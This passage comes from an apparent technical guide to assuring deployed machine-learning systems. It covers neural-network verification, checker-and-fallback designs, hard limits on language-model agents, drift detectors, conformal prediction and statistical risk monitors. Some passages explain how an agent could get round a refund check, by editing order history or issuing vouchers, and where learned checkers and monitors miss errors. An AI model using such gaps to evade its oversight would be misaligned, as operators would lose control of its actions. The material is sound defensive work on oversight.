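is 1 when at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network can compute this for each of n conditions and add up the results, with a few extra nodes to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. An input that brings the total to n solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and nobody knows an algorithm that is. This applies to the worst case, and many real networks are easier.

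### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tried their solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The developers found that 45 small networks, taking up less than 3 MB in total, could replace the table. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

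Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice between the simulated points. The solver proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead, which took about eight hours of computing in total. Another property, about distant and much slower aircraft, took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four.

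It also found violations. One network gave advice that differed from the original table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. In another case, 35 networks violated a property, but the engineers decided that their behaviour was acceptable because the property had not allowed for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice. People therefore still have to judge whether a violated property was right in the first place.

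These proofs cover only the advice the system gives. Katz and colleagues left for later work whether an aircraft that follows the advice stays clear of the other one. The proofs also take the five input numbers as given, so they don't cover a sensor that reports the wrong distance.

### How large a network can be

By 2026, three tools could each settle all 186 standard questions about the ACAS Xu networks within 116 seconds per question (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Each tool proved that the property held in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47. The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

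| Network | Parameters | Questions | Settled by the overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The questions also differ in difficulty. Some VGGNet16 questions let only one pixel of a photograph change, whereas the transformer questions exclude easy ones.

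A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. This result needs caution because the people who set the questions warn that they may not reveal a verifier's mistakes. When tools disagree, the competition counts a property as violated only if somebody produces an input that breaks it, and the question setters had already removed the images for which a strong search found such an input. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner and 94 from the fourth-place tool. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for solvers to supply proofs that others can check.

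Rounding can also make a proof invalid for the running system. Many verifiers model the network as computing with exact real numbers, but a chip rounds at every step. If a proof leaves almost no margin, rounding errors could still push the deployed network past the limit.

For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, meaning that no small change to one particular image alters the answer. The supplier of the scan model could prove that changing each pixel of an archived scan by up to 1/255 of the brightness range never removes the flag. This would protect against some noise, but it would not show that the model flags next week's urgent scans, because those are different images.

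Training a network to be more robust can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list a network trained to resist changes of 2/255 that classifies 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove the correct answer stable for 66%. A network of the same design trained to resist changes of 8/255 classifies only 57% correctly, and the correct answer was proved stable for 35%.

Proofs about a language model's text are much further away. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token messages. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only query the model may have to try every message in the set the proof covers, so a practical proof needs a set with more structure, such as messages that follow a fixed grammar. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds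 on how the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, distribute attention over the input, but it doesn't prove bounds on what the model writes.

### A checker and a fallback around the model

An organisation can enforce an output bound without proving anything about the model. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, a complex component (the "doer") proposes an action and a simple program (the "checker") checks it. If the action fails the check, a simple, trusted component (the "fallback") takes over. The ASTM standard F3269 describes a reference architecture of this kind for aircraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit the learned component's authority, not to make the component verifiable.

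Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper that Sha co-wrote, state the guarantee as a theorem. Let S(x) be the set of actions that satisfy the safety constraints when the system is in state x. Their procedure is as follows:

1. If the checker approves the model's proposed action, the system carries it out.
2. Otherwise the checker tells the model which constraint the action broke and asks for another proposal.
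3. If the new proposal passes, the system carries it out. If not, the fallback acts.

The action always lies in S(x) if the checker never approves an action outside S(x) and the fallback always has an action inside it. The proof makes no assumption about the model, so it holds even if the model proposes actions at random. But it covers only one step at a time. For the guarantee to hold at later steps, the constraints must also rule out any action that leads to a state from which the fallback can't recover.

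The guarantee depends on four conditions. The checker must be able to compute the bound from the data it receives. Its code must be correct, which is easier to show for fifty lines than for a model with a million parameters. The checker must switch to the fallback early enough for the fallback to work. The fallback must be safe from every state in which the checker may activate it.

The shop's refund limit easily meets the last two conditions. The check finishes before the payment is made, and refusing a refund keeps the total within the limit whatever has happened before. These conditions are harder to meet for a moving vehicle.

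### A braking distance worked through

Suppose a neural network chooses the speed of a delivery vehicle, and a simple program can overrule it and apply the brakes. The declared bound is that the vehicle never hits a stationary obstacle. A vehicle with speed v, a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a needs a stopping distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a).

With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s² on a dry road, a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) needs 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m to stop. At 20 m/s it needs 43.3 m. If the checker's sensor reliably finds obstacles up to 40 m away, the vehicle can stop in time from at most 19.1 m/s (about 69 km/h). The checker therefore has to cap the speed at 19.1 m/s, even on an empty road, and brake as soon as the distance to an obstacle falls to the stopping distance for the current speed.

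On a wet road the deceleration might be only 3 m/s², so stopping from 15 m/s would take 45 m. A checker that assumed a dry road would wait to brake until the obstacle was 26.25 m away, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 38 km/h. The calculation would have used the wrong friction, even though the code was correct and the brakes worked. The engineers can measure the friction, or they can always assume a wet road and lower the speed cap to about 51 km/h.

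The 40 m also needs justification. Bansal and colleagues use a detector that measures distances with a laser and groups the points by simple geometry. Earlier work had proved that it finds any obstacle of height y at distance x when y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and its settings. If we invent the values k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 m, the detector is certain to find a 50 cm high obstacle up to 40 m away, but a 30 cm high one only up to 20 m away. To be sure of stopping for the smaller obstacle, the vehicle must stay below 46 km/h even on a dry road. The declared bound therefore has to include a minimum obstacle height.

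In the earlier design that Bansal and colleagues extend, the only override was a full stop, which could slow the vehicle considerably even when the neural network had made no mistake. They therefore let the network make another proposal. The shop can similarly tell its agent that only $50 of the limit remains, so that the agent offers $50 instead of ending the conversation. A full stop can also be unsafe, for example on a railway crossing, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

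### Trials on hardware and with flight logs

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built the arrangement on a pendulum that a motor must keep upright and on a small rover with a camera and a laser sensor. The neural network ran under Linux. The monitor and the fallback ran separately on the same chip, so that a crash or an attack on the Linux side would not reach them.

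For the pendulum, the team calculated a set of states from which the fallback is guaranteed to bring the pole back upright. The monitor must switch to the fallback before the pendulum leaves that set. The method finds only part of the true set, which makes the monitor switch too early rather than too late. This calculation was not practical for the rover's surroundings, so the team instead set limits on measures such as speed and distance to obstacles. Nesti and colleagues report that the fallback prevented failures caused by the neural network on both machines, but they warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can make a system unstable. These laboratory demonstrations do not establish how often the fallback would fail over years of use.

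A runtime check can enforce an input bound too. Torens, Gupta and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked with a drone that looks for people on its landing spot (*From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*). They had recorded the training images at an altitude of 20 to 50 m, a speed of up to 10 m/s, and a pitch and roll of at most 10 degrees either way, and these limits became the operational design domain. At higher altitudes, people would look too small in the image.

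Their software turns such a description into rules for RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. Each limit becomes a trigger that reports a violation when a measured value crosses it. The team ran the monitor on logs from real test flights, and it found a violation of the altitude limit. They also validated the monitor on logs from a simulated Boeing 737 whose autopilot they deliberately steered outside its declared limits.

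The monitor read the flight logs afterwards and did not switch anything off in the air. The trial therefore shows that a machine can check flight logs against a written domain, but not that the drone would have reached a safe state in time. It also did not measure whether the detector missed more people outside the limits than inside them.

The domain gave altitude in metres above the ground, while the drone's log gave it in millimetres above sea level. Someone had to match the names and convert the values by hand, and a mistake there would produce a monitor that runs without errors but enforces the wrong limit. Torens and colleagues add that no sensor directly measures conditions such as "cloudy" or "urban", and that if a sensor is missing or fails, nobody can establish that the drone is inside its domain. In that case the learned component must not run. They left out time of day and image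 brightness, so a flight at dusk could pass all four checks.

In follow-up work, Torens and Gupta are building simulations of rain, snow, fog and changing daylight to test systems at the edges of their operating domains (*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, 2025). Changes that none of the listed limits cover, such as people wearing different clothing, require statistical drift detectors instead.

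Checking the surroundings is only one part of monitoring. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, combine an "environmental guard" with separate guards for the component's health and its behaviour. A drone inside its domain with a frozen camera would pass the environmental check but should fail the health check.

### Hard limits for language-model agents

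The architecture suits agents that act through software, because every action has to pass through a function that somebody wrote. The shop can put its $200 check inside the refund function, where it applies regardless of what the customer wrote or how the model interpreted it. The check counts earlier refunds on the same order.

The check works only if the agent cannot bypass it. An agent that can edit the order history could erase an earlier refund, and one that can issue vouchers could give away $500 without making a refund. The shop also needs a permission list, which names the functions the agent may call and blocks all others. The list might allow the agent to read orders and request refunds, but not to change orders or create vouchers. The agent must also have no control over any other data the checker relies on.

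Writing such checks separately for every agent is laborious. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing them. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The rule triggers before any transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the action, carry out a different one or have a language model reconsider it.

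Wang and colleagues tested rules in three areas and also had o1, an OpenAI language model, write rules.

| Area | Results with AgentSpec rules | Results with rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Prevented over 90% of unsafe executions | Identified 87% of risky code |
| Robot tasks | Prevented all hazardous actions in ten categories | Caught 71% of hazards; 96% of alarms were correct |
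| Driving | Prevented every tested violation of traffic law | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

The checks added only milliseconds. Rules that require a person's confirmation take far longer, since somebody has to read each request. Rules written by a model take little effort to produce, but a rule set that misses 29% of hazards needs human review before anyone declares a bound based on it. The percentages also apply only to fixed sets of test cases, and a customer looking for a gap will try other cases.

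A refund cap can stop every excessive refund, but the rules for code stopped only a little over 90% of unsafe runs, because "unsafe code" is much harder to define than an amount of money. A rule might block one command that deletes files, but a program can delete them with other commands, and no algorithm can predict the effects of every possible program. It is safer to check what the code does than how it is written. If the operating system denies the agent permission to delete anything in a folder, the agent can't delete those files, whatever command it uses.

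### When the checker is also a learned model

Suppose the shop also promises that its agent will give no misleading advice. No program can compute whether a sentence misleads a customer, so the shop has a second language model read each answer before the customer receives it. The sequence of proposal, check and fallback is still there, but the theorem no longer applies, because nobody can show that this checker never approves a bad answer. What remains is a rate:

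Pr(misleading answer gets through) = Pr(agent errs) × Pr(checker misses it, given that the agent erred).

If the agent misleads customers in 100 of every 100,000 answers and the checker misses 5% of those errors, 5 misleading answers get through. But the shop may have measured the 5% on misleading answers that its staff made up. The agent's own errors are likely to be harder to spot, for instance because both models make the same mistake about a warranty clause. If the checker misses half of them, 50 get through, ten times as many as the shop expected.

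The shop can estimate how often the checker misses real errors by collecting a sample of them and counting the misses. To support a limit of 5% with 95% confidence, the shop needs a sample of 59 real errors with no misses. If one answer in 1,000 has an error, experts would have to review about 59,000 answers to find that many. Testing the agent and the checker together for a limit of 5 in 100,000 takes about 60,000 answers with no error getting past the checker, so testing them separately saves almost no review work unless the shop can justify treating their errors as independent.

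If the checker also wrongly blocks 1% of good answers, it will block about 1,000 good answers in every 100,000 while catching at most 95 bad ones. Staff who review the blocked answers will find that more than nine in ten were fine and may start approving them without much thought.

Independence is hard to justify when the two models resemble each other. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of learned agents supervised by a rules engine, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants. The main concern there is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. Bansal and colleagues likewise recommend using different algorithms or sensors rather than copies of the same one. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system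 with three cameras. Having three helps if one lens is dirty, but if they all fed copies of one network, the copies could misread the same worn runway marking.

For the shop, asking the language model to check its own answer is the weakest choice. A different model may help, although it may have learned from much of the same text. A program that compares every price and date in the answer with the shop's database is likely to fail in different ways from the agent, but it checks only prices and dates.

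It is possible to prove that a small learned checker behaves correctly over a defined range of inputs. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included questions about two filters, one that detects questions about whether a chatbot is human and one that detects medical queries. Each filter has 128 hidden nodes and works on 30 numbers that a larger language model computes from a sentence. For each sentence, the researchers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers. The tools then had to show that the filter labels every point in the box correctly. Two tools settled all 1,080 questions, proving this for 418 boxes and finding a mislabeled point in the other 662. A mislabeled point may not correspond to any real sentence, and a customer may use a rewording that falls outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the larger model that produces the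 numbers.

The shop can also replace part of its promise with one that code can enforce. For example, the agent could leave a blank wherever an answer needs a return deadline, and a program could fill in the date from the order database. This guarantees that the date matches the database, but the sentence around it could still contain misleading advice.

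## Experiments on statistical monitors of deployed models

Code can't enforce a limit on how often the scan model misses urgent scans, so the hospital has to estimate the miss rate while the model runs. A statistical monitor either makes this estimate or tracks something easier to measure, and it raises an alarm when the measurements look abnormal. The model's inputs are the easiest to track because they are available immediately and tracking them requires no ground truth.

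### Comparing new inputs with old ones

An input-drift detector compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch. It calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both batches came from the same distribution. It raises an alarm if the p-value is low, usually below 0.05.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested three drift detectors on a classifier that checked chest X-rays for 14 conditions. They used 239,235 X-rays that a hospital group in Ontario took before and after COVID-19 arrived. One detector compared short numerical summaries of the images, another compared the classifier's outputs, and the third combined the two. The combined detector picked up the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, while the classifier's AUROC hardly changed. AUROC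 is the probability that a model gives a random patient with a condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A steady AUROC does not establish that a rate bound held. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, whereas the miss rate also depends on the score at which the model raises a flag. If every score fell by 0.1, the AUROC would stay the same but the model would miss more urgent scans. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar case in a trial of breast-screening software. The AUROC was 0.98 both on past images and in live use, despite a shift in the inputs. But after about two weeks, the software was recommending further tests for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other. Both figures were above target, so the team changed the thresholds, and the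 rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

Drift detectors also need large batches. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients, the p-value with 500 images never fell below 0.1, even for the largest increase. With 4,000 images, which the hospital would need four weeks to collect, it fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. Sensitivity also depended on which patients became more common. The combined detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for overseeing medical AI, needed fewer cases to tell two real hospitals apart using 34 recorded features. Its drift score separated them with an AUROC of 0.82 in batches of 25 patients and 1.00 in batches of 100 or more. The score detected a different hospital well, but it does not measure whether a model makes more errors there.

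Changes of similar size in a model's inputs can have opposite effects on its error rate. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, applied a model trained on Californian census data to predict income in other places. The average inputs in Washington, DC, and in South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a very large shift in tissue images that did no meaningful harm to a tumour classifier, whose scores for healthy and cancerous tissue stayed well apart. At Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, monitoring detected a real change in one of the 48 inputs to a model that predicts hospital admissions. According to *A global log for medical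 AI* (2025), such a change in a more important input could have affected predictions.

Input-drift detectors also miss changes that don't affect the images, such as a new guideline on urgent findings. Kore and colleagues recommend using drift alarms to decide when to pay for new labels and test the model again. This is sensible, but a month without an alarm is not evidence that the model missed at most 2% of urgent scans.

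### Detectors for single unusual inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input separately and rejects those that look unlike the training data. The idea is that a model is reliable only on familiar inputs.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, asked how many errors a perfect detector of this kind would catch. They paired two neural networks with 27 collections of unusual images, giving 54 scenarios. They knew which images were unusual, so they could simulate a detector that rejected exactly those. In most scenarios where the unusual images showed objects the network had no label for, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on ordinary images. It did worse when the unusual images were altered ones, such as brightened or blurred images, and it also rejected many that the network had classified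 correctly. For example, one level of brightening reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so rejecting all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

The share of errors caught also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a model gets 5% of familiar inputs wrong and every unfamiliar one. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs catches 95% of the errors. If only 1% are unfamiliar, as might be the case in a hospital, the detector catches 17%, because most errors occur on familiar inputs.

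Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should score monitors on catching the model's actual errors. They scored six real detectors both ways and got different results about which was better. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) scored 19 existing methods and a new one, CANARY, on actual errors. The table shows how well some of these methods separated wrong answers from right ones, measured by AUROC and averaged over 77 altered or unusual sets of photographs. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

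| Detector | What it measures | AUROC, ViT-B/16 network | AUROC, EfficientNet-B4 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The model's confidence in its answer | 0.854 | 0.832 |
| Energy | The combined size of the raw class scores | 0.774 | 0.675 |
| Deep kNN | Distance to the nearest training images | 0.494 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the average of each class | 0.423 | 0.776 |
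| CANARY | Confidence, plus distance from typical images of the predicted class | 0.855 | 0.841 |

The model's plain confidence beat nearly all the more elaborate methods. Even so, an AUROC of 0.854 means that in about one in seven pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the model is more confident in the wrong one. CANARY matched or improved on plain confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons across five networks, but the improvement was very small where confidence already worked well. Shin and Kim say that CANARY can't catch an input that looks typical of the wrong class. An urgent scan that looks exactly like a healthy one would be one example.

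*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises these detectors even for their original purpose. It argues that a detector based on uncertainty confuses difficult inputs with unfamiliar ones, and that larger models and more data do not fix this. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) notes that detectors which do well on varied collections of everyday photographs get worse when all the training images come from one narrow field, such as medical imaging, so good results on those collections may not carry over to a hospital.

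### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

The scan model flags a scan when its urgency score reaches a threshold, and conformal prediction is a way to choose that threshold with a guarantee on the average miss rate. The hospital takes n urgent scans that the model was not trained on, called calibration cases, and gives each a "strangeness" score. Here, strangeness is 1 minus the urgency score, so it is high when the model gives an urgent scan a low urgency score. The model will then flag every new scan whose strangeness is at or below a threshold.

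Suppose the next urgent scan comes from the same conditions as the calibration scans. Its strangeness is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order, ignoring ties. It is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score with probability k/(n + 1). To make this probability at least 1 − α, the hospital needs k to be at least (n + 1)(1 − α), and the smallest whole number that satisfies this is

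k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90. The hospital sorts the 99 scores and uses the 90th smallest as its threshold, and the model will flag the next urgent scan with probability 90/100. For a 2% limit with 149 calibration scans, k = ⌈150 × 0.98⌉ = 147. With fewer than 49 scans, k would be larger than n, so no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold.

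The guarantee does not depend on how good the model is, but a poor model must flag many harmless scans to meet it. When a model chooses among several labels, the same rule produces a set of labels that contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α. Statisticians call this probability coverage.

Coverage is an average over all cases, so it can hide a high miss rate on the hospital's old machine. The guarantee also averages over the calibration samples that the hospital might have drawn, so any particular sample may give a threshold that is too strict or too lenient. If the hospital uses the 147th of 149 scores as its threshold, there is a 43% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 2%. This is the probability of at most two successes in 149 trials with a 2% chance of success each. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is at most 2%, the hospital has to use the highest score instead,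 which matches the earlier test that allowed no misses in 149 scans.

Conformal risk control extends the method to errors that are a matter of degree, such as the share of findings a model overlooks in a scan. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case i, between 0 and 1, when the system runs at a level of caution λ, and suppose more caution never increases the loss. The hospital chooses the least cautious λ for which

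(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next case, so the expected loss on that case is at most α. If the loss is 1 for a missed scan and 0 otherwise, 149 scans and a 2% limit allow two misses in the calibration sample, which gives the same threshold as before.

Both methods assume that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a distribution that stays the same over time, so the order of the cases carries no information. If the old machine's share of urgent scans doubles after calibration, the new scans tend to have higher strangeness scores and the model misses more than 2% of them. The hospital then needs a monitor that can detect that the assumption has failed.

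### Tests that the hospital may check at any time

The most direct monitor counts the model's errors. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, says that nobody can determine a tool's sensitivity (the share of urgent scans it flags) in real time. It suggests comparing the tool's output with the radiologist's final report instead.

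An ordinary statistical test is designed for one look at the data. If the hospital tests a new month of scans every month, each time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a test that the hospital can check after every scan:

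1. Before deployment, use labelled cases to calculate an upper confidence limit on the model's usual error rate.
2. During operation, update a lower confidence limit on the current error rate whenever a new label arrives.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

The lower limit comes from methods that stay valid however often the hospital checks the error rate. If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which the hospital chooses. The method requires a loss with a known maximum, independent cases and true labels, which may arrive late, but no assumption about how the inputs change. The hospital can also replace the usual error rate with a fixed limit such as 2%.

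Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it altered ones in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, only moving the digits within the image consistently harmed the network's performance, though people would see this as the mildest change. They also calibrated another network to give sets of labels with 90% coverage. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the heaviest consistently reduced coverage by more than 5 percentage points. Their test for harmful changes ignored most of the harmless ones that a drift detector would probably report.

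A betting game shows why constant checking need not inflate false alarms. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses this approach to test whether a model's risk stays below a fixed limit. Suppose the hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the miss rate is above 2%. Each miss doubles the stake, and each urgent scan that the model flags multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, a loss of about 2%. If the true miss rate is exactly 2%, the expected multiplier is

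0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1,

so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the hospital loses on average. In such a game, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The hospital can therefore look as often as it likes, raise an alarm at 20, and have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the model's whole life.

### How long detection takes

If the miss rate is r, the limit is τ and the alarm sounds at a stake of A, the average number of labelled urgent scans before an alarm is at least about

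ln(A) / h(r), where h(r) = r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ)).

For r = 4%, τ = 2% and A = 20, this is 3.0/0.0079, or about 378 urgent scans. The hospital sees about 50 urgent scans a week, but only those with ground truth count. The table assumes that the hospital establishes ground truth for a random share of all scans, flagged or not, and that the model has been over the limit since the test began. It also assumes the best bet for each miss rate. The hospital wouldn't know that bet in advance, so real delays would be longer.

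| Share of scans with ground truth | True miss rate 3% | True miss rate 4% | True miss rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27 weeks | 8 weeks | 1 week |
| 20% | 135 weeks | 38 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 5% | 541 weeks | 151 weeks | 14 weeks |

If the hospital checks 5% of its scans, it can detect a disastrous failure within a few months, but it would need almost three years to detect that the model misses twice as many urgent scans as declared.

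The delay is much longer if the model performed well at first. A year at a 1% miss rate reduces the stake so much that, if the rate then rose to 4%, the hospital would need more than a year and a half just to win back its losses. A test of the average error rate since deployment has a similar weakness. After two years at 1%, the model could have a 4% miss rate for another year before its average reached 2%.

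A common remedy is to reset the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This replaces the hospital's guarantee about the model's whole life with one about the average time between false alarms, which is at least A labelled urgent scans, where A is the alarm threshold. A threshold of 20 would be useless here, since it guarantees an average of only 20 scans between false alarms. Raising it to 10,000 gives about four years between false alarms with full ground truth, even if the model is exactly at the limit. The delay in detecting a 4% miss rate then rises from about 8 weeks to 23.

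### Using labels sparingly

The hospital could check few scans in quiet times and many once something looks wrong. Cao proves a limit on this approach when past labels alone decide when to check more. To a first approximation, the delay in detecting a change is at least the time to gather the evidence plus 1/b cases, where b is the share of scans checked in quiet times. If the hospital checks 1% of scans in quiet times, it may have to wait 100 cases for the first label after the change.

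<ai_response_1>
Monitors can detect a rise in errors sooner if they also watch for changes in the inputs. Cao's monitor starts intensive labelling when recent inputs look unusual, but raises an alarm only if the labels show too many errors. In one simulation, the error rate rose from 7% to 14%, against a limit of 10%. Cao's monitor raised an alarm after about 1,300 cases, however small the labelling budget. The fastest of 12 monitors that relied on labels alone took 4,692 cases with the largest budget and 20,601 with the smallest.
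</ai_response_1>

The method fails when errors rise without any change in the inputs. In one such experiment, on a model that predicts travel times, Cao's monitor labelled 0.2% of cases in normal conditions and raised no alarm within 200,000 cases in any of 500 runs. Adding a second channel, which uses past labels to determine when to increase checking, reduced the failures to 49 runs. Harmless changes can also lead to a lot of unnecessary labelling. When the income model moved from California to Washington, where it made fewer errors, the monitor labelled more than 99% of cases. Similarly, a hospital that opened a clinic for younger patients might have to recheck nearly every scan even though the model was working well.

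Prinster and colleagues designed their monitor, WATCH, to avoid alarms about harmless changes. It scores how strange each new case is compared with the calibration cases, and uses a betting-based test to check whether the scores still follow the expected distribution. When the inputs shift moderately, it gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. If the weighted scores still don't follow the expected distribution, it raises an alarm. A second monitor tracks only the inputs, which helps to show whether the inputs changed or their relation to the right answers changed.

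Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift into medical-expenditure data after 500 test cases. An unweighted monitor raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH did not. For harmful changes in three datasets, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 cases to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for the corresponding method by Podkopaev and Ramdas. The speeds are not strictly comparable, because WATCH detects changes in distribution, and its alarm does not show that the error rate has passed a declared limit. WATCH also needs the right answer for each case it scores. The first versions of the WATCH paper left out a necessary assumption from the main theorem. Prinster and colleagues later corrected this and say the correction does not affect the experiments.

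A monitor can also be designed to ignore the overall error level. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests whether a loan model still separates riskier loans from safer ones, and takes the number of defaults each month as given. A bank could use this test to avoid blaming the model for defaults caused by a recession. But if the bank had promised to keep the model's error rate below a limit, it would need another monitor to check that.

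### Language models as graders

When labels from people are scarce, a second model can supply many approximate ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small set of true labels to correct them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate by the grader on all unlabelled cases + (true error rate − error rate by the grader on the labelled cases).

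Suppose the online shop's grader checks 10,000 of the agent's answers and marks 6% as misleading. Staff check another 500 answers, chosen at random, and find 20 (4%) misleading. The grader marks 35 (7%) of the same 500, so it overstates the rate by 3 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 6% − 3% = 3%. On average, this correction removes the grader's bias, however inaccurate the grader is, as long as both samples come from the same stream of answers.

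A bad grader, however, may not improve the estimate. Suppose that in those 500 answers the grader missed 2 misleading ones and wrongly marked 17 good ones as misleading. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, the same as using the staff's count of 20 in 500 alone. If the grader had wrongly marked only 4 good answers, the standard error would be about 0.5 points, as if staff had checked almost three times as many answers. When errors are rare, a grader that is right 96% of the time can still disagree with the staff almost as often as the agent errs, and it then does little to reduce the standard error.

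In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the combined monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. They usually tolerated a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which is high for a hospital. On images with gradually increasing noise, the average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm. They then monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. The average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

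Better graders helped the monitor raise the alarm sooner. The alarm came at step 461 on average with GPT-4.1 as the grader, and at step 528 with the weakest of five graders. Letting the monitor adjust how much it relied on the grader lowered these averages to 450 and 509. Even with the best grader, the alarm came 170 steps after the limit was passed, so the monitor still needed true labels.

Another correction uses the grader's two error rates directly. If the grader marks a share m of all answers, a share s of misleading ones and a share f of good ones, the true rate is

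(m − f) / (s − f).

In the example, m is 6%, s is 18/20 = 90% and f is 17/480 = 3.5%, which gives 2.8%. When s and f are close, the denominator is small and the result is unreliable. If s were 50% and f were 40%, an error of one percentage point in m would shift the estimate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report both error rates. It also advises against using one grader's calibration for several models without justification. The shop could make this mistake by keeping its old values of s and f after updating its agent, since the new version's errors may be harder to recognise.

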